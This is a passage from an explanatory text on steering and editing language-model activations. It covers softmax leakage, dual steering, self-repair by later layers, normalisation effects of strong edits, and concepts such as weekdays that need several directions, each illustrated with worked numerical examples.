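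Even an edit that is isolated at the level of scores can change unrelated probabilities, because softmax makes all the words compete. Suppose a model continues "He is my" with "father", "mother" or "friend". A gender edit lowers the score of "father", raises the score of "mother" by the same amount and leaves the score of "friend" alone. With invented starting probabilities, the results are:

| | "father" | "mother" | "friend" |
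|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 60% | 5% | 35% |
| Moderate edit | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Strong edit | 2% | 72% | 25% |
| Ideal edit with the genders equally likely | 32.5% | 32.5% | 35% |

The probability of "friend" first rises and then falls, although the edit doesn't change its score. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of leakage in Gemma 3 4B in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. They used a sentence about costs to taxpayers that stops at "to build and", and steered the next word from plain verbs to third-person forms. The usual method first gave considerable probability to the word "to", and only later to "maintains" and "operates".

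Their remedy, dual steering, moves the average unembedding instead of the final vector. This average weights each token's unembedding by its predicted probability:

φ(λ) = Σ P(y | λ) γ_y

Dual steering adds a multiple of the probe direction to φ and then finds the λ that produces the new average. If "father" and "mother" differ only along the probe direction, and "friend" also differs from them along another direction, dual steering moves probability from "father" to "mother" and gives the last row of the table.

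*The Information Geometry of Softmax* proves that, among all final vectors with a given probe reading, one whose output distribution is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence has this form. If the probabilities also split cleanly into a part for the target concept and a part for everything else, this vector changes the second part as little as possible. The proof assumes that the probe is accurate and that a closest vector exists. It covers only vectors that feed directly into softmax, so it does not rule out side effects from interventions at a middle layer.

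### Later layers that compensate

Removing a feature or component can also have less effect than expected because later components partly compensate, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer in a language model recalling facts, another attention layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers, which process each token separately, reduce the score of the most likely token. The compensation was surprising because it occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units and so favors networks with backups.

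The best-studied case is GPT-2 Small completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) disabled them and measured how much each later head's contribution changed. Two heads that normally suppress predicted words accounted for 39% of the total compensation for the loss, because they stopped suppressing "Mary" once it was no longer strongly predicted.

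In simplified numbers, the copying heads add 3 to the score of "Mary" and the suppressing heads subtract a third of that, leaving 2. When the copying heads stop, both contributions disappear, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. The suppressing heads offset a third of the loss, but they compute the same function as before, so the influence requirement still holds. This compensation is a negative path through the Jacobian.

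Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), extended the evidence to ordinary pretraining text and single attention heads. They found self-repair in later layers of several models, but it was imperfect, noisy, and varied in size from head to head. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes that apparent compensation is the release of an opposition already present in the unedited model, as in the example, and tests this account in GPT-2 Small and four instruction-tuned models. It also notes that the usual measurement becomes less reliable further from the output, so researchers may have found compensating components only in late layers because they could not detect earlier ones.

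Setting a feature to zero may therefore leave much of its concept in the output. Self-repair might be one reason why the old animals sometimes remained after Miller and colleagues swapped features, though their experiment did not test this. The model can also counteract an inserted concept, since a component that suppresses whatever the model is predicting will suppress the new word. Measuring an edit's effect on the final output captures all these reactions, but measuring a feature's direct contribution to the scores does not.

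### Edits outside the usual range

Training shapes a network's response only to activations that occur during training. A strong edit can produce an activation that the later layers never received in training, and then even a good local estimate of the edit's side effects may be useless.

Normalisation is one cause of entangled effects. Transformers typically rescale an activation to a standard size before a layer receives it. Suppose two orthogonal features have strengths 3 and 4, and the network divides by the length of the vector, which is 5. The layer then receives 0.6 and 0.8. Raising the first strength to 12 increases the length to 12.6, so the layer receives 0.95 and 0.32. The second value falls by more than half, although the edit changed only the first feature.

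The effect of a given strength depends on the size of the activation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average activation length of 772 in Gemma's chat version. At that length, adding a unit-length feature at strength 200, at a right angle to the activation, would shrink all other readings by only about 3% after normalisation. In a model with much smaller activations, the same edit would shrink them drastically. Normalisation alone is unlikely to explain large side effects in Gemma at this strength, but the edit can still push the feature far outside its usual range.

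Miller and colleagues chose an insertion value of 200 mainly because it removed the old concept well. Accuracy on the arithmetic problems with swapped names varied by no more than six percentage points across all penalties and all insertion values from 10 to 500, so it was of little use for detecting excessive edits. In the animal swaps, the new animal appeared much less often at the highest value, which made this test more sensitive.

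Mueller and colleagues steered each feature far above its usual maximum, so the side effects they measured could also come partly from extreme activations. Repeating the selectivity test at naturally occurring strengths would show how much of the entanglement remains.

Choosing the strength relative to the model's own activations partly remedies this. Yao and colleagues describe one method that scales each edit by the standard deviation of activations along the chosen direction. They warn that the same coefficient can mean quite different things in different steering methods, because some normalise their vectors and others do not. Another remedy is to copy the feature's value from a real run, but this carries the same risk of unusual combinations as the channel swaps of Besserve and colleagues.

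### Concepts that need several directions

A single direction is not enough to represent some concepts. Yao and colleagues cite 2025 work by Engels and colleagues, which found that language models represent days of the week and months as circles and use this two-dimensional structure in their calculations.

Ordinary steering fails here because it adds the same vector whatever the starting day. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97). The vector (−1.22, 0.97) moves Monday to Wednesday, but adding it to Thursday gives (−2.12, 1.41) rather than Saturday. That point is about 2.5 times as far from the centre as any real day, and its nearest day is still Thursday. The two coordinates are orthogonal, but changing either one alone does not correspond to any simple change of day. Moving forward two days requires rotating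 the point by two sevenths of a circle, which changes both coordinates by amounts that depend on the starting day.

Representing a category can also take several dimensions. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* represents a category with several values as a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one value at each corner, and tests this on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. Marinov and colleagues found that English, German, Dutch and Swedish form something like a tetrahedron. In a regular tetrahedron, the directions from English to German and from English to Dutch are 60° apart. These concepts are not causally separable, so there is no reason to make their directions orthogonal, and a penalty that did so would distort the category.

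The polytopes are weaker evidence than the circles. Golechha and colleagues obtained similar shapes from categories of random words, because a few points in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always form the corners of a polytope. The circles are more convincing because the models' calculations depend on them.

SAEs may divide a concept among many features, as they did in the grammar experiment. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because the concepts have more than one dimension, although an SAE might also split a one-dimensional concept. In either case, changing one feature leaves the others at their old values, so later layers receive contradictory information about the concept.

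An engineer can instead edit the whole group of directions, for example by copying all of its coordinates from a text where the concept has the desired value, which keeps the coordinates consistent. This requires knowing which directions belong to the concept, and any direction included by mistake also edits another concept.
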